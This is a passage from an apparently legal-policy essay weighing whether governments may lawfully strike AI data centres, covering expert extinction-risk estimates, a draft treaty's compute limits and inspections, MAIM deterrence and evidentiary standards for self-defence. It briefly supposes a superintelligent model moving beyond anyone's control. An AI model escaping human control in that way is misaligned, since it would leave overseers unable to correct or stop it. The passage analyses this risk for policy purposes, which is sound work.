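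Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the world, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent that year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent.

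At the pessimistic end, *If Anyone Builds It* calls building superintelligence with anything like present knowledge "global suicide". Someone who believes that would consider every project on course to build superintelligence dangerous, and would be uncertain only about which projects those are.

These figures cannot be used directly in the calculation, because the experts were answering different questions, none of them about the danger of a particular data centre, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. The figures do show that informed people differ widely, so two governments with the same intelligence could reach opposite conclusions about whether to strike.

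Experts also disagree about timing. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts from 2028 to 2033 for when AI will be able to automate AI research, after which many people expect progress to speed up sharply. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He also doubts that there is a clear red line, because a developer can add computing power in small steps without ever giving a rival an obvious moment to act.

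The draft treaty would help with some of this. Its inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, which should reduce false alarms, at least in countries that had joined. It would also give governments a definite limit to enforce by banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But that limit is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues estimate that two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four or five times that much computing to train.

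The limit on computing was set low because nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous model. That is reasonable for a ban, where the result of excessive caution is a cancelled training run. But a breach would be weak evidence to justify an air strike, because someone could exceed the limit without endangering anyone.

### The argument that waiting may be fatal

Proponents of force have a good reply to these worries about evidence. Proof that would satisfy a court might arrive only after a superintelligent model is beyond anyone's control, leaving no second chance. In that case, a government that waited for proof would act too late. On this view, a 27 per cent chance of extinction is frighteningly high and does not justify doing nothing.

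In legal terms, this reply concerns evidence and when a State may act. It is strongest when someone is preparing an attack. Some lawyers think an attack is imminent once the victim is about to lose its last real chance to stop it, even if the attack itself would come later. If they are right, and Borland were building a superintelligence in order to attack Arland, Arland might not have to wait until the weapon was finished. But this view concerns only how early a State may respond to an attack. It does not make a reckless business an attacker, or help determine whether the target is military or whose survival is at stake.

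The amount of time a government would have also creates a difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections allow months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which they think is long enough for rivals to intervene. But a government with months to act could also try negotiations, sanctions and the Security Council, so it would be harder to show that bombing was necessary at the start. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, has argued that the process might take only days or weeks. That might leave no time for diplomacy, but it would also leave very little time to find the right data centre and check that the warning was not a false alarm.

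Attacking an AI project can also be fatal. Delaney considered how the United States might respond if China attacked its AI projects, and gave only about a 60 per cent chance that it would back down rather than risk a third world war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead States to attack too early or by mistake, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They may be right about the cause, but that would be a poor reason to relax the rules on evidence, which matter most when frightened governments are likely to misjudge each other.

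Some lawyers support the proponents' complaint that the law responds too late. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, calls the present rules "myopic" because they deal with starting and fighting wars and neglect the peacetime development of military technology, and he wants to reform them. The draft treaty's inspections and training limits would be such a reform for superintelligence, and States could adopt them without Article XII.
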